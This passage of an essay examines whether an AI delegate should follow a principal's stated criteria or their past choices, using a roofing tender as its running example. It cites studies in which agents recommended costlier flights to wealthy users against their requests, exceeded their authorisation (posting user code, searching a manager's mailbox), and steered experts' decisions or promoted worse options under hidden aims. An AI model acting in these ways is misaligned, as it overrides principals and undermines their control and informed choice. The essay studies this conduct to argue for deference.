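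There are four main positions on what the delegate should do. It could follow the owner's stated criteria, follow the record of their past choices, or do what the owner would endorse on reflection. It could also use the record as information but let the owner decide whether to depart from the instruction.

### The statement governs

Under the first position, the stranger gets the job. One argument for this is that the instruction is the owner's decision about future tenders, while the record shows only what the owner did in past ones. An owner who wants to stop favouring acquaintances can write down three weights and hand the job to a delegate, but this fails if the delegate infers the old habit from the files and repeats it. An owner whose delegate sticks to the weights can also predict its awards and work out what went wrong after a bad one. Sometimes the weights bind the owner too, as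 in a public tender.

Putting the statement first is hardest to defend when an instruction leaves out something too obvious to mention. Suppose the stranger went bankrupt this morning. The bid still scores 82, but no owner would want the delegate to sign. The owner surely never meant the weights to cover bankrupt bidders, but the delegate can't learn that from the text of the instruction. It has to know something about what owners want, so even a delegate that puts the statement first must supply some of what the instruction leaves out. The bankruptcy doesn't by itself justify giving the contract to the acquaintance, because the delegate could hold the award and report the problem.

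### The record governs because it predicts better

If a delegate's job is to choose as its principal would, it should follow whichever better predicts the principal's choices, the statement or the record. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, the record predicted slightly better than the prompt, but when the models were given both, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, put the case for inference into mathematical form. (Smitha Milli later led the audit of Twitter's ranking.) In their model, a person repeatedly orders a robot, meaning any autonomous system, to take some action. The robot can obey or do something else. The value of action a in situation s, written R(s, a), is a weighted sum of the action's features, such as its price, much as in policy capturing. The person knows the weights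 and the robot does not. The person also makes random errors, as in the model by Evans and colleagues. The robot's *autonomy advantage* is how much better it does, on average, than a robot that always obeys:

autonomy advantage = average of [R(s, robot's action) − R(s, ordered action)]

If a robot has the right model of the person, updates its estimate of the person's weights after every order and acts on that estimate, it never does worse on average than an obedient robot. If the person makes mistakes, it eventually does better, but only by sometimes disobeying. All the orders reflect the same weights, so the robot can learn what the person wants from many orders and recognise the occasional mistake. The more erratic the person, the more the robot can eventually gain, but the longer it takes to learn.

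A delegate that corrects its principal's mistakes needs to know which features matter to the principal. Suppose a principal issues 100 orders, ten of them mistaken. A delegate that has learned exactly what the principal values can correct all ten. But suppose 20 of the correct orders depended on whether the roofer answers the phone, which is not in the delegate's files. Those orders also look like mistakes, so the delegate reverses 30 orders, 20 of which were correct. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot with missing features disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. Developers who are unsure what a principal cares about should therefore give the delegate too many features rather than too few.

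The robot can also check for missing features. It obeys the first ten orders and, for each, looks for the weights that best explain that order alone. If it has the right features, those weights will nearly always lead it to the action the person ordered. If they often don't, a feature is probably missing, and the robot should go on obeying. The owner's delegate could look for old tenders in which the winning bid was more expensive, lower in quality and slower than a losing one. No sensible weights on price, quality and delivery time can explain such a choice, so either the owner made a mistake or the list of criteria is incomplete.

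Milli and colleagues conclude that, for now, robots should err on the side of obedience. Their model gives the delegate even less licence to overrule the person than it seems to, because an order in the model is a single action, such as "hire this roofer", not a general set of weights. The model also counts only results, so it leaves out whether the person minds being overruled.

Following the record works worst when the owner has resolved to change, because the old tenders will keep predicting the old habit. A high match rate on old tenders isn't evidence against the resolution until the owner has personally made some new choices.

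### Agents that inferred too much

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested how agents act when they have both a request and a lot of information about the person making it. They ran 325,000 trials with 13 models from four families. In each trial, the agent recommended five flights, health insurance plans or computer science doctoral programmes from a fixed list of 200. The 32 invented users, all called Alex, differed in five ways, including whether they were wealthy or low-income. The agent could look these details up or, in some trials, read the user's email. The researchers compared the average price of the five recommendations for wealthy and low-income users who had made the same request.

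Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every field where they gave usable results. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect overall, with a gap of $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. Most of the gap came from recommending more expensive options to wealthy users rather than cheaper ones to low-income users. Across models, the flights recommended to wealthy users cost $85 more than those recommended to users the agent knew nothing about, while those recommended to low-income users cost $51 less.

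This could be a reasonable inference when the user just asks for a flight, since the request doesn't mention comfort and richer people may well prefer to pay for it. But some users asked for the cheapest flight. The table shows the gap between wealthy and low-income users for the three models with published results on that request.

| Flight recommendations | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
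|---|---|---|---|
| Full profile, average of all requests | $177 | $107 | $198 |
| Requests for the cheapest flight | $208 | $21 | $20 |
| Profile without financial details | $17 | −$11 | $4 |
| Ten emails instead of a profile | $91 | $23 | $59 |
| Only two of the emails | $175 | $68 | $248 |
| Subject lines only | −$1 | $1 | −$2 |

Opus 4.8 inferred a lot from users' wealth when the request left room for interpretation, and mostly stopped when it did not. Gemini 2.5 Flash overrode the request. When users asked for the cheapest flight, its recommendations averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for low-income users. Each average covers five flights, so it had to exceed the $91 price of the cheapest, but that can't explain why the same request produced such different lists. The agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else.

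When users asked for a flight under $200 instead of the "cheapest" one, the gap nearly vanished for most of the capable models, although not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that an agent may read "cheapest" as the cheapest flight this person would be comfortable with. An owner who won't pay more than $42,000 should therefore state that limit instead of asking for a "low price".

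Hiding the financial details largely eliminated the gap, but hiding the user's employment increased the insurance gap by 40% for GPT-5.5, from $122 to $171 a month, perhaps because the model relied more on the financial details it could still see. Limiting how many emails a model could open could also make matters worse. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two, it opened the two about money first in 97% of trials.

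Priyanshu and colleagues call this "adversarial delegation", though they don't suggest the agents intend harm. The users were invented and nobody bought anything, so the trials can't show how much real people would lose. They do show that some agents will follow a guess about their principal over a plain request. A delegate that has worked out that the owner likes acquaintances could override the owner's weights in the same way.

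### Remembered preferences in the wrong place

A real preference can have no bearing on a particular decision. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations in which the user's preference and request stay the same, but the preference should guide only one of the two answers. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. The user can afford it in the first situation but has only enough credit for coffee from an urn in the second. Claude Opus 5 recommended hand-poured coffee in the first situation and, in the second, told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later.

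Eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs that Lu and colleagues scored. Both answers suited their situations in 4% to 18% of pairs. The models did much better when choosing from four ready-made replies, with seven of the eight getting 54% to 66% of pairs right. A stricter prompt helped somewhat, lowering GPT-6 Astra's rate of applying the preference in both situations from 71% to 54%. Another AI model judged the written answers, so the exact figures are less certain than the pattern.

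Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, found a similar split in small and medium-sized open models. On one test, Google's Gemma-4-31B correctly rejected 99% of the preferences that did not apply when it was asked only whether they applied, but when asked to write the response, it used those same preferences so freely that they scored 9.44 out of 10 for leakage. The model still had the information it needed to tell which preferences applied, but having to write an answer pushed it towards applying them all. A developer could therefore have the delegate decide which parts of the record are relevant before it sees any request to choose a bidder, although this would need its own test.

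A delegate that acts may make the mistake in a setting that nobody reads. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of users' private habits before setting them professional tasks. In one scenario, the memory that a user skims novels could lead an agent to run a quick check instead of a thorough one before merging a large product catalogue. Across eight models, such memories shifted 38% to 83% of the critical settings in a harmful direction, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. Dabas and colleagues had refined the scenarios to maximize these harmful shifts, so the rates are a worst case.

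Researchers have found that memory software often drops the context when it stores a preference. "The owner hired a known roofer in 12 tenders" might become "the owner prefers people they know", which the delegate could then apply to choosing an auditor. Better models may not solve this. In one test reported in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), more capable models were worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The opposite failure also occurs. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences and found that they could often recall a preference but failed to act on it.

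### What the principal would endorse on reflection

The third position treats both the statement and the record as imperfect signs of what the owner would want after thinking it through with the relevant facts. This explains why an agent shouldn't exploit a weakness for potato chips or sign with a bankrupt roofer. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an ambitious version, in which an AI would serve the wishes people would have if they were better informed and had more time to think.

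Political theorists have argued about a similar idea for centuries. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgment, and betrays them if he gives it up to their opinion. Theorists call a representative who uses his own judgment a *trustee*, and one who votes as the constituents would a *delegate*. The owner's AI agent could be a trustee or a delegate in this political sense.

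Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had language models play both parts for 100 invented American voters. As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for the voter. One version combined short-term and long-term estimates:

U = α × U(short term) + (1 − α) × U(long term)

The model then voted for the option with the higher U. A lower α gives the long term more weight.

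On issues where experts largely agree, trustees that emphasised the long term mostly voted with the experts more often. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. On contested issues, the trustees moved towards the model's default, which is the position it took when it had no voter to represent. GPT-4o's agreement with its default rose from 63% to 83%, and average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Republican voters' views were represented worst. On contested issues, 19% of the votes cast for them matched the models' defaults when the models acted as delegates, compared with nearly 62% when they acted as trustees.

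The voters were invented and the models are now old, but the pattern is still a warning. The models' defaults already matched the experts' views on every issue where the experts agreed with each other. Both results could therefore occur because a model that has to judge what is good for someone tends to fall back on its own view, which looks like good judgment when that view is right.

In the bidding case, the delegate has no expert consensus to rely on. On reflection, one owner would be proud of standing by an old roofer, and another would be embarrassed. A delegate that decided this alone might have learned from procurement textbooks that personal ties are suspect, and would then award the job to the stranger, claiming that the owner would want this on reflection. It might also make the opposite mistake. The owner couldn't easily prove it wrong, because the reflection never took place.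 Bristol's voters could at least remove Burke, who gave up the seat in 1780 when he saw he would lose. The third position therefore gives the delegate a good question to ask the owner, but little justification for answering it on the owner's behalf.

### Only the principal can authorise a departure

The fourth position treats the record as evidence of what the owner wants, but not as authority to override the instruction. The delegate may use the record to fill gaps in the instruction, but the owner must approve each award that overrides it before the award takes effect. In the bidding case, the delegate would tell the owner that the weights favour the stranger by eight points but that the owner has usually hired acquaintances in such cases, and would then let the owner choose.

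People are entitled to make their own decisions even when someone else could predict them. A wife who knows exactly how her husband will vote still can't cast his ballot. Asking the principal to ratify the delegate's inference also shows it to the only person who can say what is wrong with it, while it can still be corrected without harm.

On this view, the delegate has enough reason to pause if the record suggests that the owner would object to an award, because pausing usually leaves the decision with the owner. But the delegate can't treat a prediction that the owner would approve as actual approval.

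The position is hardest to defend when the owner is on a plane, rain is coming through the roof and both bids expire at midnight. Waiting may then be the worst choice. The delegate can hire the stranger, because the instruction covers that, or pay someone to cover the hole for a week if the mandate allows it. It still has no authority to hire the acquaintance against the stated weights. Even without an emergency, an owner who has to approve everything saves no time and soon stops reading the requests, so the delegate has to weigh whether each question is worth asking.

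### What agency law adds

American agency law comes close to the fourth position. Section 2.02 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, covers human agents such as brokers and buyers. An agent has authority to do what the principal's communications state or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. The test is how the agent reasonably understands those communications and objectives when deciding how to act. The agent may therefore act on a reasonable belief about what the principal wishes, but must base that belief on what the principal has communicated.

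Under the rule, an agent who knows what the principal meant can't use the literal wording as an excuse to do something else, and one who doesn't know has to read the words as a reasonable person would in the circumstances. On that reading, a request for the cheapest flight from Melbourne would not cover one with a two-day layover. But even a correct guess about the principal's wishes doesn't justify an action unless it is also a reasonable reading of the instruction. A buyer who had read the owner's files might suspect that the owner wants the acquaintance to win. It would be hard to call that a reasonable reading of an instruction that gives 100% of the weight to other criteria.

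The law is only a model here, because the *Restatement*'s commentary treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as agents with duties of their own.

Whether tolerated past practice counts depends on whose practice it was. The *Restatement* recognises that people communicate through conduct as well as words, so the owner's 12 awards to acquaintances can help the delegate interpret an unclear word. If the owner always chose roofers who gave a long guarantee, "quality" probably includes the guarantee. But the owner made those awards before there was a delegate to address, and wrote the weights afterwards, so the earlier conduct is hard to read as cancelling the later instruction.

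Suppose instead that the delegate has itself hired acquaintances against the weights on three small jobs, gave the reason each time, and the owner paid without comment. The older *Restatement (Second)* said that a principal who acquiesces in a series of acts indicates that the agent may perform similar ones in future. That seems a sensible rule for a delegate too, with some limits:

- The owner must have known the reason. An owner who saw only a reasonable invoice tolerated the price and nothing else.
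- Three gutter repairs do not cover a $44,000 roof.
- A new instruction ends the practice.

Without the first limit, a delegate could create its own authority by overstepping in ways too small for the owner to notice.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) turns duties from the *Restatement* into tests for AI agents that negotiate refunds, bills and sales. In 30% of the situations, the simulated principal tightened the agent's limit partway through, and a deal that met only the old limit counted as a breach. Of the agreements that 17 open-weight models reached, 48% breached at least one duty. A simple rule-based program, written with some knowledge of how the test worked, got the right outcome without a serious breach in 92% of scenarios, so the duties could be met.

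### How often agents exceed their authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents respect an instruction when no technical barrier stops them from exceeding it. The researchers collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and built 286 tasks from them. In one, a user asks an agent to find the cause of a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the answer but also posts the user's code on the forum from the user's account.

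The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, which covered four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and framework. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.1% against 19.3%). The agents also took an unauthorised action in 19.1% of the tasks they completed, so completing a task did not indicate that an agent had stayed within its authority.

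In matched tasks, agents went wrong more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions planted by outsiders (17.6%). Some of these pressures resemble the owner's case, such as an old instruction that still seems to apply after circumstances have changed, or conflicting criteria that the principal lists without ranking. Every task contained some such pressure, so the 19.2% is not the rate to expect in everyday use.

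Agents that consulted the principal before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may have helped, but the tasks that prompt questions may also differ from those that don't. In 68% of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked a question, the first question came after the first unauthorised action.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents 648 tasks that each offered a permitted but laborious route and an unauthorized shortcut. An agent asked to draft a follow-up email, for example, might search a manager's mailbox for useful details. The most capable of 13 models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, usually by collecting data they had no permission to see. Overstepping was usually unnecessary, since at least one run completed the job within bounds on 86% of the tasks examined.

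Cao and colleagues found that models that completed more tasks also overstepped more, but Zhang and colleagues found no such relationship. Cao's comparison included weak models that often failed to do much of anything, permitted or not, while Zhang's had only four models, all fairly strong. So an agent may need some capability to overstep, but more capability may not make overstepping more likely among agents that can already do the work. Either way, the owner's delegate is likely to treat a file it can read as one it may use unless the mandate says otherwise.

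### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should treat instructions. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by who gave them. It directs models to follow explicit instructions and to address implied intent within reason, without overstepping. On long tasks, the model should work within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user, which covers the sub-goals it may pursue and the side effects it may cause. The model may not adopt goals of its own, such as increasing a company's sales.

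Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgment. Claude should interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally", and attend to the person's deeper goals, unstated standards and long-term wellbeing. It should respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude may object but should then fix it the user's way. It should not take high-stakes autonomous actions that its principals have prohibited or would prohibit if asked.

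Both documents encourage filling gaps in a principal's instructions and discourage overriding what the instructions say. OpenAI's relies more on settling the scope in advance, and Anthropic's relies more on judging what the person would want. However, the clause about what principals would prohibit uses that judgment only to restrict what Claude does. This fits the idea that an agent can hold back because it expects an objection but can't treat expected approval as authorisation. Neither document has a rule for cases where a principal's stated weights conflict with their record of choices. The rules describe how the companies want their models to behave, and models from both companies exceeded their authority in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

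### Defaults for a delegate

The fourth position is the best starting point because it uses the record without letting an uncertain inference replace the principal's decision. Unless the principal has given other instructions, the delegate should follow the stated criteria until the principal changes them, and use the record to interpret them.

| Situation | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The bids tie on the stated weights | Let the record decide, and tell the owner | The instruction names no winner, so this is filling in |
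| A word such as "quality" is unclear | Interpret it in the light of past choices | A reasonable agent reads instructions in context |
| The weights favour one bid and the record another | Propose the bid the weights favour, and report the conflict before signing | The record is evidence of a wish, but the owner has not authorised the departure |
| The instruction leads to a result no owner could want, such as hiring a bankrupt firm | Hold the award and report the problem | A likely objection justifies a pause, but does not authorise another bidder |
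| The owner says an old habit is over | Follow the statement and stop using the older choices | Past choices cannot show that a new resolution is insincere |
| The owner has set a spending limit | Keep to it, even if the owner seems able or willing to pay more | A limit restricts the mandate, whatever the owner's wealth or habits suggest |
| The owner knowingly let similar departures stand | Continue for jobs of the same kind and size, until told otherwise | Informed acquiescence communicates a wish |
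| The preference comes from another part of the owner's life | Leave it out | Agents tend to apply remembered preferences too widely |
| The weights also bind the owner | Follow them, and refer any request for an exception to whoever can grant it | The owner cannot waive other people's rights |
| The owner is unreachable and waiting would do harm | Take the most easily reversed step that the mandate covers | Urgency does not enlarge the mandate |

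## When to ask the principal, how to ask, and how to stay correctable

To decide which conflicts between the weights and the record to raise, the delegate has to compare the interruption to the owner with the mistake a question might prevent. Reporting every conflict would sometimes mean interrupting the owner over a gutter repair, but a delegate that reported none would sign contracts the owner would have stopped.

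### What a question is worth

The delegate should ask when its best action without asking has a greater expected loss than asking does. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) is an early statement of this idea. His program LookOut read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in between, and drafted the appointment if it was high.

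In the new tender, the stranger's bid scores 82 on the owner's weights and the acquaintance's scores 74. A stranger also outscored an acquaintance in eight earlier tenders, and the owner chose the acquaintance in seven of them. That is a share of 0.875, but eight cases are too few for a reliable estimate. A common correction adds one imaginary case of each outcome, which gives a probability of (7 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.8 that the owner wants the acquaintance this time.

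Suppose that wrongly following the weights would cost the owner the equivalent of $500, mostly through a strained relationship. Wrongly departing from them would cost $1,500, because the delegate would have ignored its instructions and left the firm with a worse bid. Answering a question would take $20 worth of the owner's time.

| Action | What could go wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hire the stranger | The owner wanted the acquaintance (80%) | 0.8 × $500 = $400 |
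| Hire the acquaintance | The owner wanted the weights followed (20%) | 0.2 × $1,500 = $300 |
| Ask | The question takes up the owner's time | $20 |

Asking is by far the cheapest option, and the case for it is even stronger than the table suggests. The owner has not authorised the delegate to depart from the weights, so without an answer the delegate would have to follow them, at an expected loss of $400.

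If p is the probability that the owner wants the acquaintance, departing from the weights has a smaller expected loss than following them when (1 − p) × 1,500 is less than p × 500, which means p is above 0.75. Eight cases are too few to show whether p is that high, since the 95% interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.98. But the delegate can decide to ask without knowing this, because even if p were 0.98, hiring the acquaintance without asking would have an expected loss of $30, which is more than the cost of the question.

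The owner's answer could also be wrong, perhaps because they misread the bids. If they had a 10% chance of answering wrongly whichever bidder they wanted, asking would still be worthwhile, with a total expected cost of $90: $20 for the question, $40 for the risk of wrongly hiring the stranger and $30 for the risk of wrongly hiring the acquaintance. However, if the owner agrees to whatever the delegate seems to suggest, the answer contains no information, and the delegate will have spent $20 of the owner's time to make the choice it would have made anyway.

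### When the mistake is cheaper than the question

For a small repair, both losses might be a hundred times smaller. The expected loss would then be $4 for following the weights and $3 for departing from them. A question would still cost $20, so asking about this one repair is not worthwhile.

The acquaintance now has a $1 advantage, but the delegate should still hire the stranger. That advantage depends on p being above 0.75, which the record does not establish, and the owner has not authorised the departure. The delegate can note the conflict and proceed with the hire.

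The delegate should also consider its notes together. If the firm orders 20 such repairs a year, following the weights every time has an expected loss of $80. Asking the owner once how to handle small repairs would cost less, even if the question took twice as long to answer as one about a single job. A delegate that considered each repair separately would never ask, and the owner would never learn that the losses were adding up.

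The dollar figures are guesses, and an owner is unlikely to supply them. But the owner can give instructions that have a similar effect, such as "ask me about anything over $5,000" or "save up the small ones until Friday". A developer can check how wrong the guesses would have to be to change the decision. In the large tender, departing from the weights would be cheaper than asking only if the question cost over $300, and following them would be cheaper only if it cost over $400.

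### How often to consult the same person

These calculations assume that the owner's answers are equally reliable whenever the delegate asks. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) considers answers whose reliability depends on when the question is asked. It studies robo-advisers, programs that invest a client's savings automatically and have to decide how often to ask about the client's attitude to risk.

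In their model, a client's dislike of risk changes for several reasons. The adviser can allow for the client's age and the state of the economy by itself, but it learns about personal changes, such as a loss of income, only by asking. The trouble is that recent market returns distort the answer:

reported dislike of risk = actual dislike of risk × e^(−β × s)

Here s is the average amount by which market returns have beaten expectations since the last consultation, and β is how strongly the client reacts to such surprises. After a bad month, s is negative and the client sounds more cautious than they are. Over longer periods, good and bad months tend to cancel out, so s is usually closer to zero. An adviser that asks less often therefore gets less distorted answers, but they go out of date between consultations.

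Capponi and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the adviser's average error and prove that a single interval between consultations minimizes the error it gives. The table applies the formula to values from their illustrations: a 5% chance each month of a personal change, a market volatility of 20% a year and a β of 4.

| Time between consultations | Average error in the client's estimated tolerance for risk |
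|---|---|
| 1 month | 18% |
| 4 months | 12% |
| 12 months | 18% |

For this client, asking every four months is best, and asking every month is about as bad as asking once a year. The best interval would be about seven months if the client reacted twice as strongly to the market, and about three months if personal changes were twice as likely. An adviser should ask constantly if the client's answers are never distorted, and needs to ask only once if the client's circumstances never change.

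Robo-advisers already discourage frequent revisions. Capponi and colleagues quote guidance from Wealthfront, which lets clients change their risk score only once a month and suggests that people who try to change it more than three times a year find another manager.

The model is theoretical, and nobody has tested it on clients. It also assumes, oddly, that the adviser can see the market returns that distort clients' answers but does not correct the answers. An adviser that knew how strongly a client reacted to those returns could remove much of the distortion and ask more often.

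For the owner, the equivalent of a bad month might be a stranger's roof that leaked last week. The delegate still has to ask about an urgent tender, but it can wait a few weeks before asking whether the owner wants to avoid strangers in general. If the owner volunteers such a rule right after the leak, the delegate should follow it and later check whether the owner still wants it.

### Whether language models notice that they should ask

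A delegate can only decide whether to ask a question if it notices that its instructions do not settle the choice. Tests from 2025 suggested that language models often fail to notice. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) removed details from programming tasks. Models that asked for the missing details used them well, but models had trouble telling incomplete tasks from complete ones. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu et al., 2025) simulated users who planned trips and revealed their preferences gradually. Even the best models uncovered fewer than 30% of those preferences by asking.

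Hosseini, Khanna and Wang isolated the problem in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) by giving models formal lists of preferences. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, it follows that they prefer A to C. If they have only said that they prefer A to B and A to C, the right response is that their preference between B and C is unknown. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model OSS-120B on both kinds of question.

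The models did much worse when the preferences did not settle the answer, and in several settings they almost never recognised that it was unsettled. Among these cases, they did best when an item was missing from a list, and worst when nothing was missing and they had to work out that the stated preferences did not imply an answer. The owner's files pose this harder problem, since they can be complete and still not show whether acquaintance should count.

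In one test, the models compared two bundles of items, neither of which was better item by item. All four nearly always chose the bundle containing the single most preferred item, even if it held nothing else and the other bundle held 20 items. They seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption. A delegate could make the same kind of assumption if an owner listed price, quality and delivery time without weights. It might award the job to a bid that was $50 cheaper but much worse on quality and delivery time, just because price was listed first.

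Giving the models a "not enough information" option helped Gemini recognise unanswerable questions, but Claude began choosing it for answerable ones. A developer who simply tells a delegate to ask when unsure may get similarly uneven results. All four models date from 2025, so current ones may do better, but a developer should check the model they use.

Frequent questions are not evidence of good judgment either. Blockchain News reports that in Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude stopped to ask for clarification on complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its pauses and clarified a vague request in 13%. The researchers cautioned that it might not be stopping at the right moments. Zhang and colleagues found that questions can also come too late.

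The owner's delegate can use ordinary software to detect conflicts without relying on the model. The software can score the bids by the weights, apply the known-bidder rule, and stop the award whenever the two pick different bidders. The delegate can also ask questions when the model is uncertain, for example about a word that has two meanings.

### How the delegate's own view shapes the answer

People who hand work to an agent may believe that they still make the important decisions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents a trial of whether experts do. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes the trial's 50 analysts, all recruited for their experience in estimating cause and effect. Each analyst worked with Claude Code to study a fictional farming cooperative's advisory programme, then recommended whether to expand or end it.

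*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the four choices the analysts made along the way, each between two reasonable options. They included whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs, and whether larger farms should count for more. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The agent made the best honest case for its option and had instructions to switch if the data clearly supported the other one.

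On the four choices, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's view had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, about 17 percentage points, and this was not statistically significant. But predictions of the recommendation based on the coin flips for the four earlier choices were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This exploratory analysis suggests that an agent can influence a decision through the steps that lead up to it, even if the person makes the final choice.

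The owner's delegate also makes choices before it asks anything, such as how to convert prices into points. If another reasonable scale would reverse the order of the options that scored 82 and 74, the delegate needs to tell the owner.

Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. A delegate therefore cannot check whether its question was neutral by asking the owner for reasons, because the owner may sincerely repeat reasons the delegate supplied.

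Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, reports that the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Many analysts may have had no opinion for the agent to change. But when analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

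The owner should be harder to sway than the analysts, because the owner knows the roofers, while the analysts were new to farming. The trial also used one task with invented data, and the agent had instructions to argue for one side. However, an agent without such instructions can still consistently favor one side. According to Cornelißen, Claude chose the same five options in 91% of runs when nobody had assigned it a view.

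The delegate's questions may be unfair even if the owner finds them helpful. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people rated their options before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. They raised the share of people who preferred such an option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of people still called those advisers helpful, depending on the adviser and the kind of decision.

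### When the question creates the preference

Even an honest delegate has to decide what to tell the principal first. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Humans are not agents* that this choice can determine the principal's answer. He imagines someone who does not want to live beyond 100 but will always want to live another year. Their long-term and short-term preferences conflict, and they have no settled view about which should take priority.

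An assistant who arranges a person's diary has to introduce them to one of two philosophers. One will persuade them to follow their long-term preferences, the other their short-term ones, and whichever they meet first will convince them permanently. The assistant cannot defer to the person's wishes, because the introduction determines what those wishes will be. Armstrong points out that an AI that helps people while learning their preferences will often be in this position.

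The example allows no escape, but real people can hear both arguments in one sitting and change their minds later, and some of the analysts in Anthropic's trial rejected the agent's view. The argument still applies to an owner who has never considered whether friendship should affect contracts. That owner may resolve to be stricter if the delegate begins with the money the firm could have saved, or to be loyal if it begins with the years of good service.

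No order is perfectly neutral, but the delegate can reduce the order's effect by presenting both considerations together and asking for the owner's view before giving its own. It can also raise the subject again later with the considerations in the opposite order. If the owner's answer changes, they have not yet formed a stable view, and the delegate should apply each answer only to the tender it was given for and leave the instruction unchanged.

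### Wording the question

A leading question might be "You nearly always go with people you know, so shall I give this one to your usual roofer?" It treats a habit as a rule, mentions only one bidder and makes "yes" the easiest reply. "Your criteria favour the stranger. Do you want to make an exception for a friend?" steers the owner towards the stranger, because it assumes that friendship is the reason for the exception and could make the owner feel guilty about it.

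A fairer question would be longer:

> "Your weights give the new bidder 82 points and the roofer you know 74. In eight earlier tenders, listed below, a new bidder also scored highest on your weights, but you chose the person you knew in seven and the new bidder in one. I don't know why. You may, for example, have known something about their work that isn't in the files, wanted to keep up a relationship, or been short of time. Which bid do you want this time? For later jobs, should I keep to the weights, change them, or ask you again? You can answer only the first question, and you don't have to give a reason."

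The list of cases lets the owner correct the evidence. They may remember that one of the strangers withdrew, or that two of the acquaintances were the same firm. The one exception belongs in the list too, because it may show what would make the owner choose a stranger again.

Offering several reasons makes it easier to admit to any of them, but it may also lead the owner to pick one that sounds good, so "another reason" has to be a real option. Changing their order each time stops the same reason from always coming first.

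An owner may answer differently in front of the staff, so the delegate should send the question to the owner alone. The delegate should also say who will be able to read the answer. If the principal is a purchasing manager whose employer can inspect the files, the delegate must not promise that the answer will be private.

Asking about the rule as well as the case keeps the delegate from reading too much into one award. If there is time, it is better to ask about the rule before the owner knows who has bid. An owner who knows the bidders can bend the criteria to suit a favourite, as people did in Uhlmann and Cohen's experiment. The delegate could ask in January how much extra the owner would pay for a roofer the firm has used before, and apply the answer in March.

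Each answer gives the delegate a different amount of authority.

| The owner's answer | What the delegate may do |
|---|---|
| "The roofer I know," with no reason | Award this contract to the acquaintance, and return to the weights next time |
| "The roofer I know, because she comes out on Sundays" | Award this contract to her, and propose emergency cover as a criterion that strangers can meet too |
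| "Keep to the weights" | Hire the stranger, and stop raising the old pattern unless something changes |
| "I'll pay up to 5% more for someone we've used before" | Apply this as a stated criterion from now on, within the limit |
| No answer | Treat the silence as no permission to depart from the weights |

The longer question might cost $60 of the owner's time instead of $20. That is still far less than the $400 expected loss from following the weights in the large tender, but it is too much to spend on a single gutter repair.

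### Why people rarely correct their delegates

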